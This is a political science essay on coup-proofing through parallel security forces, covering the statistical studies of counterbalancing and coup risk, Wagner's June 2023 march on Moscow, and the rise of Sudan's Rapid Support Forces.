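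Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, tried to explain a null result of this kind. They suspected that the relationship was curved, which a linear test could easily miss. In data for 1975 to 1999, they found that coup attempts become less likely as a country approaches two equally strong forces, and more likely beyond that point. They expected the same pattern in whether coups succeed but did not find strong support for it. Their result counts against the idea that each additional force makes a ruler safer, though countries with an effective number of three forces may differ from those with two in many other ways.

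De Bruin finds no overall reduction in attempts. Jerg Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, agrees. Gutmann writes that his own research, including a 2016 article with Martin Gassebner and others, left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He would have liked De Bruin to run the same tests with the older measures, to see where the answers change. That would be worth doing, because the main studies differ in their measures and periods as well as their results:

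| Study | Period | Measure | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | 1961–2000 | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less often |
| Powell (2012) | 1961–2000 | Effective number | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Effective number | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No strong support for an effect |
| De Bruin (2020) | 1960–2010 | State Security Forces dataset | No fewer | Less often |

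De Bruin finds that coup attempts rise in the year after a ruler creates a counterweight. VanMeter reports that the risk of an attempt is higher after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but that new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect.

The lack of a statistically significant result for presidential guards and militarised police does not show that they are safe to create. There may be no effect, or there may have been too few cases to detect one. Two estimates can also be close to each other but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so showing that militias are more dangerous than guards would require testing the difference between them directly.

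### Do counterweights cause coups, or does fear of coups cause counterweights?

Belkin and Schofer found that regimes at higher risk of a coup have more counterweights. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may raise a new guard, and if the plotters strike six months later, the statistics will show a new force followed by a coup attempt. This reverse causation could produce De Bruin's result even if new forces never provoked a coup attempt.

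Suppose 20 rulers each face a 20 percent risk of a coup attempt in the coming year and 80 others each face a 5 percent risk. Fifteen of the high-risk rulers and five of the others each create a new force, which has no effect. The average risk among these 20 rulers is (15 × 20 + 5 × 5)/20, or about 16 percent, compared with about 6 percent among the 80 who did nothing. The new forces seem to have nearly tripled the risk. Even if they had halved it, the rulers who created them would still face an average risk of about 8 percent, which is higher than the 6 percent among the rest.

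Researchers can reduce this distortion by comparing countries with similar incomes, regimes and histories of coups, but they cannot see the rumours and intelligence reports that a ruler acted on. According to VanMeter, De Bruin believes that new counterweights provoke coups but acknowledges that the data cannot rule out the alternative.

The difference between types of force is some evidence for De Bruin's view. If fear of a coup fully explained the pattern, one might expect more attempts after rulers create any kind of force. But the difference could also reflect what rulers feared, since they may choose different forces for different dangers. A ruler who suspects a plot may want an intelligence service to uncover it, while one who only wants a better bodyguard may expand the palace guard when the risk of a coup is low.

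Using data on 145 states between 1976 and 2005, Böhmelt and colleagues found that countries that have had coups tend to copy the level of counterbalancing of other countries with a similar history, but found no such effect among non-democracies in general. Their models also show that a country's effective number changes slowly. If it is one unit higher in one year, it will be about 0.74 higher in the next, other things being equal. Most of the usable comparisons are therefore between different countries, which may also differ in other ways.

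The bias may also run the other way. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, argues that rulers do less coup-proofing when the risk of a coup is high, because the army can deter them by threatening a coup. Her statistical results support this. If she is right, many rulers create counterweights when they are already fairly safe, and that safety, rather than the counterweights, may explain why some studies find fewer coups in counterbalanced countries. De Bruin's finding would then be more striking, since coup attempts would be rising after a period of relative calm.

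Sudduth and the earlier writers could both be right if rulers want counterweights most when they are in danger but can create them only when the army is too weak or divided to object. A failed coup may provide such a moment, because an army that has just lost its boldest officers is poorly placed to resist a new rival. De Bruin observes that rulers who survive a coup often use it to justify repression, as President Erdoğan did in Turkey in 2016, when he purged the army and the public service. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* put online in November 2025, examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing by dictators.

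If rulers often create counterweights soon after defeating a coup, another attempt in the following year may come from remaining members of the original plot, or from officers who are angry about the purge and would have been just as angry without the new force.

### Whether civil war becomes more likely

De Bruin found that once a coup has begun, counterweights make it more likely to escalate to civil war, though it seldom does. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell asks more broadly whether countries with more parallel forces have more armed conflicts of any kind between the government and its opponents.

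Powell's data cover 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, with one observation for each country in each year, or 1,104 in all. A civil conflict begins when fighting between the government and an organised opponent over territory or control of the state kills at least 25 people in a year. This threshold takes in many small rebellions that most people would not call wars. With other factors held at their median values, Powell estimates the yearly chance that a conflict will begin as follows:

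| Effective number of ground organisations | Chance of a new conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 percent |
| 2 | 1.8 percent |
| 3 | 3.2 percent |
| 4 | 5.9 percent |

If these chances stayed the same for ten years, a country with one organisation would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one new conflict, compared with about 46 percent for a country with four.

The estimates come from a logistic regression, or logit, a standard method for events that either happen or do not. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A chance of 1.1 percent corresponds to odds of 0.011/0.989, or 0.0111. Powell's coefficient for coup-proofing is 0.549, so one more effective organisation adds 0.549 to the natural logarithm of the odds. This multiplies the odds of a new conflict by *e*^0.549, or about 1.73, an increase of about 73 percent. Starting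 from a chance of 1.1 percent, this calculation gives 1.9, 3.2 and 5.5 percent for one, two and three more organisations, close to Powell's own figures.

The standard error is 0.25, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.06 to 1.04. One more organisation might therefore raise the odds by only 6 percent, or nearly triple them. Powell estimated the uncertainty in seven ways, and in three of them the result is significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

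Some of the conflicts were also coups, because a coup that kills 25 people can count as a civil conflict in these data. Powell warns that this overlap probably exaggerates the connection between coups and civil conflict. The estimated chance of a new conflict is 7.7 percent in a year with a coup attempt and 1.3 percent in a year without one. The regression controls for coup attempts when estimating the effect of coup-proofing, but its outcome variable still includes bloody coups.

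Powell's explanation is that coup-proofing leaves the regular army too weak to deter or defeat rebels. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the air force accidentally bombed the government's own troops during rebel invasions of Shaba province in the 1970s. President Mobutu had better-trained paramilitary units but refused to send them. Purges may also be part of the explanation, because they can give rebels experienced soldiers and a grievance. Powell cannot separate the effect of purges from that of parallel forces, because there are no reliable figures on purges across countries.

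Mobutu's decision suggests a condition that Powell later tested. A ruler whose palace guard could crush a small rebellion may not dare to let it leave the capital. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, gives the example of Nuri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister, who took personal control of the country's special operations force and enlarged it from about 4,500 to 10,000. In June 2014, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from 800 Islamic State fighters in the north. That August, amid rumours of a coup in Baghdad, Maliki deployed elite troops around the capital.

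Powell's later study covers 107 authoritarian countries between 1971 and 2011 and excludes events that were really coups. It estimates each country's yearly risk of a coup attempt from its wealth, economic growth, type of regime, military size and spending, and the time since its last coup, among other things. It then asks whether the effect of parallel forces depends on that risk. In the basic model, one more effective organisation changes the logarithm of the odds of a new conflict by

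−0.298 + 0.775 × *r*,

where *r* is 1 for a coup risk of 10 percent a year, 2 for 20 percent, and so on. At a risk of 10 percent, another organisation raises the odds of conflict by about 60 percent, and at 20 percent it multiplies them by 3.5. Where there is no risk of a coup, the estimate is slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. For a country with three effective organisations, Powell puts the yearly chance of a new conflict at 1.5 percent when a coup is very unlikely, 2.7 percent when the risk is 10 percent and 5.8 percent when it is 20 percent.

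This probably explains why the effect appeared so clearly in the earlier African data, since Africa has had more coups than any other region in recent decades. The later analysis is more careful but still inconclusive. When Powell compares each country only with itself at other times, the estimate rests on 45 countries and becomes less precise. The measure of coup risk is also a prediction from other statistics, so an error in it will affect any result that depends on it.

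*Capital gains*, a 2026 article in *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, examines how counterbalancing changes the relationship between government troops' distance from the capital and how well they fight.

A parallel force can also affect what the army does when civilians rise against the ruler. Dworschak reviews two 2016 studies of soldiers who defect to an opposition movement. Marianne Dahl found that defection is more likely where the government has counterbalanced the army, while Philipp Lutscher found that it is least likely at a moderate level of counterbalancing. But Dworschak concludes from his own analysis that dividing forces so that they can specialise makes defection less likely, because better equipped soldiers expect to win and have fewer grievances.

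Tunisia's first president, Habib Bourguiba, kept a large police apparatus alongside a small but well-funded army. The army resented being ordered to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. Under his successor, Ben Ali, rivalry with the police alienated the army from the regime, according to research that De Bruin cites in Good Authority. In the uprising of 2010 and 2011, officers refused to use force against civilians to save him, and the police could not keep him in power alone. A count of forces would show a divided security apparatus under both presidents, but not how the army's position had changed.

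### How often the parallel force is the attacker

None of these cross-national results measures how often a parallel force turned on the ruler or the army. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup covers attempts by soldiers and by other members of the state, so a regression on the number of forces counts a coup attempt by the presidential guard the same way as one the guard fought to stop. Both are recorded as coup attempts in a country with a counterweight.

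This gap could hide a serious danger. In a hypothetical set of 100 coup attempts in counterbalanced countries, the army makes 90 and the guard makes 10. If a quarter of the army's attempts succeed and four-fifths of the guard's do, the overall success rate is about 30 percent. A ruler who saw only that figure might be reassured, even though a coup attempt by the guard would be far more dangerous than one by the army.

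Researchers could make a better count from existing data. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2026) lists coups and was revised in February 2026. Albrecht and co-authors have compared coups by the plotters' rank and found that attempts by senior officers are much more likely to succeed than those by lower and middle ranks. Researchers could also compare coups by the plotters' units, matching the units in each coup to the forces in De Bruin's dataset. This would take judgement, because a coup often involves parts of several forces, and some units join only when they see who is winning.

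Even that count would leave out many irregular forces. Powell's 2017 study includes paramilitary organisations only if they are formally part of the state, which would exclude a private company or a militia with unofficial government support. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (Carey, Mitchell and Lowe, 2013) lists pro-government militias around the world, but only from 1981 to 2007. De Bruin's data stop in 2010 and Powell's in 2011. Wagner's march on Moscow and Sudan's war both came later, so any lessons from them have to come from the details of what happened.

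## The Wagner Group's march on Moscow, June 2023

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, which Russia had built to fight abroad, seized an army headquarters and drove towards Moscow, two weeks after the defence ministry announced a plan to absorb it. Almost everything known about the march comes from reporters, analysts who wrote within days or weeks, and participants with reasons to mislead. The order of events is fairly clear, but the numbers and motives are not.

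### From deniable force to army

Wagner's first fighters appeared in eastern Ukraine in 2014, while the Kremlin denied any involvement. From 2015 the group supplied ground troops for Russia's intervention in Syria, which spared President Vladimir Putin an unpopular deployment of regular soldiers. It then worked for rulers facing rebellion in several African countries, sometimes taking stakes in mines as payment, according to Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group’s Aborted Run on Moscow*. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a former convict who had grown rich as a caterer under Putin's patronage.

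Wagner was private mainly in name. Jack Watling writes in RUSI's *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* that most of its money and equipment came from the GRU, the military intelligence directorate of Russia's general staff. GRU officers used Wagner units as cover, and a GRU brigade arranged equipment transfers to Wagner in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Vladimir Alekseyev, the GRU's first deputy head, was responsible for much of Wagner's growth. So although Wagner was outside the army's normal chain of command, it depended on part of the general staff for its weapons.

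Wagner had perhaps 8,000 men in April 2022. The regular army was taking heavy losses in Ukraine and Putin was putting off mobilising reservists, so the state let Prigozhin offer convicts their freedom in exchange for fighting. Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin's Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) gives an estimate of 50,000 fighters, 40,000 of them convicts. That was probably the peak, in the winter of 2022–23. Bremmer's *Russia's aborted coup, explained* puts Wagner's dead in the battle for the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut at more than 20,000. The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* puts its strength at the time of the march at about 20,000. These figures are roughly consistent if thousands more were wounded or had earned their release.

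During the war, Wagner also received tanks, armoured vehicles, rocket artillery and mobile air-defence missiles. A ruler worried about a coup would not normally give such weapons to a businessman, but Wagner needed them to fight the Ukrainian army.

Three days after the march, Putin admitted for the first time that the state had funded Wagner. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* (2023) quotes him as saying that the state spent 86.262 billion roubles on pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023, and another 110.179 billion on insurance. Janes (2023) reaches a total of more than 276 billion roubles, or nearly $3 billion, by adding 80 billion that Prigozhin's Concord companies received for feeding the army. Without that catering money, Wagner's share was about 196 billion. Putin's claim that the state had "fully funded" Wagner conflicts with Watling's account, in which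 African concessions paid for some of its operations. Putin had a motive to leave out the concessions, because he was hinting at the time that Prigozhin might have stolen public money.

For months, Prigozhin released obscene videos accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of incompetence and of denying his men ammunition. Almost anyone else would have been imprisoned for such videos, but Putin stayed silent. In CSIS's panel discussion *Prigozhin's Uprising* (2023), Catrina Doxsee thought Putin was letting the rivals keep one another in check so that he did not have to rebuke any of them. Another panellist, Jeffrey Mankoff, suspected that Wagner really was short of supplies at Bakhmut, partly because Putin had begun to see it as a threat.

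### The order to sign contracts

On 10 June 2023 a deputy defence minister announced that Wagner's members would have to sign contracts with the ministry (Ashby and Glantz 2023, United States Institute of Peace). The order, which Putin approved, applied to all volunteers outside the regular forces and set a deadline of 1 July. It would have put Wagner under the army's command. The Loop describes it as a decree disbanding every Russian private military company. Crisis Group describes it more narrowly as an order to sign contracts, which is more convincing because other companies continued to exist.

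Prigozhin's bargaining position was getting worse. Wagner had left the front after Bakhmut fell in May, and the regular army was holding off a Ukrainian counteroffensive without it. The journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov point out in a 2023 article for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that this weakened his claim to be indispensable. Russian state enterprises had also been forming their own military companies since January, on the government's instructions, so Prigozhin would soon have been one contractor among many.

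Prigozhin thus faced the commitment problem that absorption creates, with Shoigu and Gerasimov on the other side. His men could sign and keep drawing state pay, but he would lose command of the force and perhaps the African businesses it protected.

American intelligence agencies reportedly saw Wagner stockpiling equipment near the Russian border in the weeks before the march, and concluded that Prigozhin had set his plan in motion after the contract order was announced on 10 June. ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* (2024) also describes the order as the apparent final trigger. Prigozhin said he was responding to a missile attack on one of his camps on 23 June, but Crisis Group doubts that he could have planned so large an operation in a day.

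### 23 and 24 June, hour by hour

On Friday evening, Prigozhin released a video in which he rejected the government's reasons for invading Ukraine. He then accused the army of firing missiles at a Wagner camp and killing his men. The ministry denied it, and journalists who examined footage of the damage thought it looked staged. Prigozhin used the messaging service Telegram to announce a "march of justice" against the military leadership. The Federal Security Service (FSB) opened a criminal case against him. Alekseyev and another general close to Wagner, Sergei Surovikin, recorded appeals to its fighters to stop.

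Military vehicles entered Rostov-on-Don, a southern city of a million people, at 3:27 a.m. on Saturday, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's live log, *Wagner withdraws from Moscow, Prigozhin leaves for Belarus after striking deal* (2023). At 5:15, according to the log, Prigozhin reported clashes with the military and said that 60 to 70 law enforcement officers had joined him. At 5:53 he announced that Wagner controlled the headquarters of the Southern Military District, the main command centre for the war in Ukraine. The log gives no time zone, so Moscow time may have been later. Inside the building he confronted Alekseyev and a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the two generals as effectively his hostages. He had reportedly hoped to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov, but neither was there.

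By Saturday morning, Wagner's armoured columns were driving north. One source close to the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk put the Moscow-bound force at about 5,000 men. British intelligence reportedly estimated that 8,000 took part in the rebellion as a whole, while Prigozhin claimed 25,000. Putin denounced an "armed mutiny" on television (Meduza's translation, *We’re faced with a betrayal*, 2023). Prigozhin replied that the president was "deeply wrong", his first direct attack on Putin, according to the BBC's *Wagner chief's 24 hours of chaos in Russia*.

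Around midday, Russian aircraft attacked the column near Voronezh, about halfway to Moscow, and destroyed at least one truck. Wagner fired back. According to Meduza's *Prigozhin's aborted rebellion* (2023), the only losses confirmed at first were a helicopter and a plane, though two more helicopters were reported lost. Five days later, Crisis Group counted six helicopters and an Il-22M command aircraft lost, and at least 13 people dead. An estimate based on the crews such aircraft carry puts the possible death toll as high as 29.

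In the early afternoon, the column stopped by the highway near Yelets, about 400 kilometres south of Moscow, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline* (2023). Local authorities dug up roads with excavators and blocked others with trucks and school buses. Soldiers prepared defences along the Oka river, south of the capital.

How much closer Wagner came is uncertain. Prigozhin said his fighters came within 200 kilometres of Moscow, and *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023) reports that some reached Kolomna, about 120 kilometres from the city. But the northernmost place where video or photographs confirmed their presence was about 330 kilometres away.

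At 8:30 pm on Saturday, Belarusian state media announced that President Alexander Lukashenko had persuaded Prigozhin to halt. Prigozhin said in an audio message that his men were turning back to avoid bloodshed. Wagner left Rostov at 11 pm as residents cheered.

Under the deal, the state would drop the charges and Prigozhin would go to Belarus. Fighters who had stayed out of the rebellion could sign contracts with the ministry. NPR (2023) reported that Putin also said those who did not want to sign could go home or follow Prigozhin. Lukashenko's role in the deal is in doubt. Crisis Group found it hard to believe that he had rescued the situation, and according to other reports, Putin's chief of staff and the secretary of his Security Council conducted the final talks.

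### Why so few units fought or joined

Russia's ground forces did almost nothing to stop the march. Borogan and Soldatov write that, of all the forces the defence ministry had in the region, only aircraft received orders to attack the column. The army had not collapsed, since it kept fighting in Ukraine. Wagner made it easier for the army to hold back by letting combat flights to Ukraine take off and by driving past every city on its route except Rostov.

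The FSB had officers inside Wagner to watch it, but they did nothing. Its Rostov branch barricaded itself in its building, and its Moscow headquarters appealed to Wagner's fighters to arrest their leader. The FSB was more active far from the column, searching Wagner's offices in St Petersburg. British intelligence reportedly found that Russian agencies had also threatened the families of Wagner's commanders.

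The National Guard is an internal security force of several hundred thousand men that answers directly to Putin. In the Rostov region its units, including Chechens, avoided Wagner. A Chechen commander later said that some of his men had come within 500 to 700 metres of Wagner, but they never fought. In Moscow, the National Guard, FSB troops and the Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, took up positions outside important buildings, but the column never reached them.

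Uncertainty about Putin's wishes explains much of this. He had tolerated Prigozhin's insults to the generals for months, so officers could reasonably wonder whether the two men were still in touch. A general who opened fire might learn the next day that the president had made a deal. Borogan and Soldatov note that Putin did make one, at least for a time, and that officers also remembered October 1993, when President Boris Yeltsin drew the army into a political crisis by ordering it to shell parliament. Crisis Group suggests that even after Putin's speech, some may have thought Prigozhin was acting on Kremlin orders.

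*Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Putin's officials keep their posts by being loyal and avoiding risks, and he does not let ministers work with other agencies on their own initiative. Keeping commanders separate makes it harder for them to plot together, but also to organise a defence when the ruler is slow to give orders. At the CSIS event, Doxsee described footage of police officers standing aside because nobody had told them to act.

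Some officers may also have agreed with Prigozhin. The Carnegie Endowment thought he might well have secret sympathisers in the army and security services, since nobody resisted even after Putin called his actions a "stab in the back". But officers who were waiting to see who would win would not have resisted either. Standing aside was fairly safe, because Prigozhin professed loyalty to the president and demanded only that two unpopular men lose their jobs. In the terms of Paine's model, the army did not expect to lose much if he got his way.

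For the same reasons, few units joined Prigozhin. Western officials told reporters that he had counted on part of the armed forces to join, and that the FSB discovered the plan two days before he meant to carry it out, which forced him to improvise. Many of Wagner's men knew nothing about the plan in advance. According to The Loop, only a minority followed him. Like the plotters in De Bruin's account of the coordination problem, he had to appeal for support in public.

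Surovikin was the general most likely to join Prigozhin. He had worked with Wagner in Syria, and Prigozhin had called for him to replace Gerasimov. An analysis in Common Dreams argued that once Surovikin refused, other generals were very unlikely to join. Watling adds that members of the elite could not predict which side the men in their intermingled organisations would take. Whoever moved first might break the government but not survive the consequences.

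Civilians mostly stayed out of it too. No crowd came out to defend Putin, and some people in Rostov brought Wagner's men food. Mankoff contrasted Russian civilians with the Turks who stood in front of tanks in 2016 to stop a coup against President Erdoğan.

### Was Wagner a counterweight?

Commentators often treat Wagner as part of Putin's coup-proofing. Modern Diplomacy, for example, lists it among several armed groups outside the army's chain of command. It certainly was a parallel force, but the National Guard has a much better claim to be a counterweight:

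| | Wagner | National Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014, then operations abroad | Created in 2016 to divide the security services further and protect Putin's position |
| Commander | Prigozhin, a businessman with no official post | Viktor Zolotov, one of Putin's closest allies |
| Position in June 2023 | Camps in occupied Ukraine and near the border | Units across the country, including Moscow |
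| Weapons | Tanks, rocket artillery and air defence | Too few heavy weapons, in Zolotov's view |
| Source of supplies | Mostly the GRU, part of the general staff | Its own command, separate from the defence ministry |

Wagner was poorly placed to stop a coup, because it was hundreds of kilometres from the places that plotters would need to seize and depended for supplies on the military it would have had to fight. The best argument that Wagner was a counterweight to the army is that it served as a political check on the generals. Its success at Bakhmut embarrassed them, and its leader's complaints gave Putin a second opinion on the war. Lassila and Zavadskaya write that informal commanders can help a president limit the ambitions of official elites. Such a check may have been useful to Putin, but it would not have stopped a coup. Wagner's history better fits their description of Russia's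 private military companies as extensions of the army that can get things done where the bureaucracy cannot.

Wagner did serve as a counterweight abroad. In the Central African Republic it acted as a palace guard for President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, and FPRI's *Africa Faces the Unintended Consequences of Relying on Russian PMCs* argues that it protected the rulers there and in Mali from coups as much as from rebels. It also caused some of the same resentment as counterweights elsewhere. Military police in the Central African Republic reportedly mutinied because of friction over Wagner's indiscriminate violence.

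Putin's Russia therefore had a real counterweight with too few heavy weapons and a heavily armed expeditionary force with little reason to be loyal. Glantz, in the analysis with Ashby, thinks the system of divided forces worked as intended, because nobody in the elite joined Prigozhin and several services guarded the capital. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is harder to judge, because the guards in Moscow never had to fight, while those near Rostov had the chance to fight and avoided it.

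### A negotiation, a mutiny or a coup attempt

Borogan and Soldatov regard the march as a violent contract negotiation. They compare Prigozhin to the mercenary captains of fifteenth-century Italy, who renegotiated their pay mid-battle. The timing and the day-long talks support this view. Watling likewise thinks that Prigozhin, who had lost regular contact with Putin, acted in a way that Putin could not ignore. He takes Prigozhin's meeting in Rostov with Alekseyev, who had overseen Wagner for years, as a sign that the two were negotiating while the column moved.

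Others put more weight on the attack on Shoigu and Gerasimov, and call the march a mutiny. Mankoff argued that Prigozhin wanted Russia to fight the war harder under different commanders. The panel's moderator, Max Bergmann, said that coup plotters usually seize the television station first and declare themselves in charge, which Prigozhin did not try to do. According to an analysis on Russia Matters, mutineers in other countries also present themselves as patriots with grievances and deny that they want to overthrow anyone. But such a denial could be self-protection, since leaders of failed coups can expect harsher treatment than mutineers.

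These two readings are compatible. Prigozhin could save his company by removing the men who wanted to absorb it, and Borogan and Soldatov themselves call the event a mutiny, not a coup.

The case for calling the march an attempted coup depends more on what Prigozhin did than on what he wanted. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* argues that power in Russia is so closely tied to the presidency that anyone who attacks the chain of command also attacks the president. It also cites Wagner's promise that Russia would soon have a new president. Bremmer calls the event an "aborted coup". Putin likened it to 1917, when mutinies in the army helped to bring down the state. Pavel Baev, writing for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, considers it too weak for a coup attempt but too serious for a protest.

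Wagner could count as part of the state because the state funded it, but Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt also requires an intent to remove the leader. There is little evidence that Prigozhin meant to remove Putin. He reportedly tried to telephone him on the afternoon of the march, which would be unusual during a coup, so "mutiny" is the better word. If his column had entered Moscow unopposed, the mutiny might soon have become a coup, because Prigozhin would have controlled the capital of a president who had just called him a traitor.

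If researchers classify the march as a mutiny, they will leave it out of counts of coup attempts, even though it was probably the most serious armed challenge Putin had faced in 23 years.

### What became of Wagner

For two months the deal seemed to hold. On 29 June Putin met Prigozhin and Wagner's commanders at the Kremlin for three hours, The Independent reported after Putin's spokesman disclosed the meeting. The authorities also returned 10 billion roubles in cash they had seized. On 23 August, Prigozhin's private jet broke up in the air north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people on board. The dead included Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's military founder, and Valery Chekalov, who ran its logistics. The Kremlin denied involvement, but most analysts assume that it ordered the killing. On 25 August, Putin decreed that members of paramilitary units must swear allegiance to the state.

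Any commander who considers a similar deal will know how this one ended. Putin gave up little by promising Prigozhin safety, and Prigozhin could not enforce the promise once he had sent his column back to camp.

The state had begun to break up Wagner before Prigozhin died. In Syria, on the first night of the rebellion, Russian officers summoned Wagner's commanders to an air base while Syrian military intelligence cut the group's communications. Fighters then had to sign contracts with the defence ministry, at lower pay, or leave the country. Dozens refused, and the Russians flew them out. Prigozhin had rebelled to prevent this absorption, and it succeeded in Syria because the men were isolated and had nowhere to march.

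In Africa, the defence ministry created a successor to Wagner called Africa Corps. FPRI describes it as commanded by the ministry, specifically by the GRU, which had supplied Wagner all along. Africa Corps took over many of Wagner's men and clients and opened new missions in Burkina Faso and Niger. Other Wagner fighters joined the National Guard.

The National Guard gained in other ways. Within days of the march, Zolotov argued that his troops needed tanks and heavy artillery to deal with the next mutiny. Baev observed that the regular army would have to give up resources for this while it was under pressure from the Ukrainian offensive. The weapons would make the National Guard a stronger counterweight, but also a more dangerous one if its commander became disloyal. Russia also allowed regional governors to set up armed companies, under the National Guard's supervision, to keep order and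 protect the borders in wartime.

By 2026 Africa Corps, which Russia had brought under its defence ministry, had taken over most of Wagner's work, with mixed results. Wagner handed its mission in Mali to Africa Corps in mid-2025, and *“Mission Accomplished” Undone* (Tharp, 2026) reports that a year later the new force had lost ground that Wagner once held. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Wagner had suffered serious defeats in Mali too. In the Republic of the Congo, Africa Corps had by September 2026 spent a year in President Denis Sassou-Nguesso's security detail, according to Africa Intelligence's *Eyeing oil projects, Africa Corps draws closer to Denis Sassou-Nguesso* (2026).

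Wagner survives in the Central African Republic, where it had the most businesses. *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that, after months of difficult talks between the two governments, Wagner kept its security and commercial contracts there and Africa Corps agreed to reduce its presence in the capital. It is not clear who is in charge of Wagner. Africa Intelligence describes the fighters as belonging to Dmitri Sytyi, a long-serving Wagner manager, while *Спадкоємець ПВК Вагнер* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, names Prigozhin's son Pavel as head of the business.

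Russia kept its parallel forces after the march, but it ended the independence of Wagner, the most dangerous one, and spread armed men among more organisations, most of them under the defence ministry or the National Guard. Lassila and Zavadskaya expect this to make conspiracies harder, because the groups compete with one another, but they call it a possible "ticking time bomb" for the state's monopoly on violence. The exception is the Central African Republic, where Moscow was still bargaining with Wagner's men three years after the march. This suggests that a parallel force is hard to absorb when it has its own income and a president who depends on it, as Wagner does there.

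## Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) already had thousands of men around Khartoum when they went to war with Sudan's army on 15 April 2023, whereas Wagner had to drive hundreds of kilometres to threaten Moscow. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the country's leader, commanded the army, and his deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the RSF. Four years earlier the two forces had joined to remove President Omar al-Bashir, who had created the RSF partly to protect himself against the army.

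### From the Darfur militias to a second army

Sudanese governments had relied on militias since at least the 1980s, partly because the army's ordinary soldiers had little interest in fighting for their officers. Most of the officers came from the Nile Valley, while most of the soldiers came from poorer regions. Militias were also cheap because, instead of paying them, governments encouraged them to pillage opponents' villages (Craze and Makawi, *The Republic of Kadamol*, 2025).

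In 2003 non-Arab groups in Darfur, in western Sudan, rebelled because the central state had neglected them. Bashir's government armed Arab camel herders to fight them, and these militias became known as the Janjaweed. About 300,000 people died between 2003 and 2005 from violence, hunger and disease. Hemedti was then a young commander under his uncle. In 2006 Bashir sent him to fight a rebel offensive in North Darfur, and Hemedti used the campaign to hunt for a man who had stolen some of his camels. When he could not find the camels, he called in air strikes.

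A peace agreement that year required the government to disarm the Janjaweed. Many of them revolted, including Hemedti's men, according to the political scientist Brandon Bolte. The government weakened Hemedti enough to make him negotiate, then won him back with weapons, money and eventually official status. He had therefore resisted disarmament and come out stronger long before the dispute that led to the 2023 war.

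Bashir formed the RSF from former Janjaweed and put it under the intelligence service, not the army. In 2013 it had about 6,000 men, and nearly all its leaders were Hemedti's relatives. That year it violently suppressed demonstrations in Khartoum, and in 2014 and 2015 it burned villages in Darfur. Parliament later formalised the force by law. In 2017 Bashir moved it under his own office and appointed Hemedti its commander. Sudanese intelligence officers trace the regime's loss of control to this decision, because it made the RSF part of the regime, whereas earlier militias had been the regime's tools.

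| Date | Change | Official superior of the force |
|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | Bashir forms the RSF from former Janjaweed | Intelligence service |
| 2017 | Bashir moves the RSF and appoints Hemedti | President's office |
| 2019 | After Bashir's fall, the generals cancel a law that put the RSF under the army's joint chief of staff | The presidency, which was vacant |
| December 2022 | A political agreement provides for absorption into the army | In dispute |

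### Money from gold and from Yemen

Sudan lost 75 percent of the value of its oil exports when South Sudan became independent in 2011. The discovery of gold in Darfur the next year gave Sudan a new source of hard currency, but the government needed armed men to hold the gold fields. Some of the richest belonged to Musa Hilal, a Janjaweed leader and Hemedti's main rival. According to Lechner (2025), in *A History of Outsourced Violence*, the government tried in 2017 to merge Hilal's militia into the RSF. After Hilal clashed with Hemedti over the merger, the government arrested Hilal that November and gave his mining assets to Hemedti's RSF.

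Writers disagree about how much gold mattered to the RSF's finances. United Nations investigators estimated that Darfur's mining sites brought Arab militias $123 million a year between 2010 and 2014. Craze and Makawi think this is almost certainly too high and that the later profits went to Hemedti's family company, not to the RSF. In their account, the force's own budget came overwhelmingly from the Sudanese state and from fighting abroad. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024) gives gold more weight and says the RSF invested the proceeds in a network of as many as 50 companies. Both accounts may be largely right, since Hemedti's family ran both the companies and the force, and Craze and Makawi warn against treating the two as independent.

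In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) contracted Bashir's government to supply soldiers for their war against the Houthi movement in Yemen. Burhan commanded the army's contingent and Hemedti the RSF's. An RSF soldier earned $22,000 for six months, plus about $10,000 on returning home. The army paid its soldiers in Sudan far less. RSF troops also came back with Saudi weapons and combat experience, while the army's contingent had stayed on the Saudi border and had not fought.

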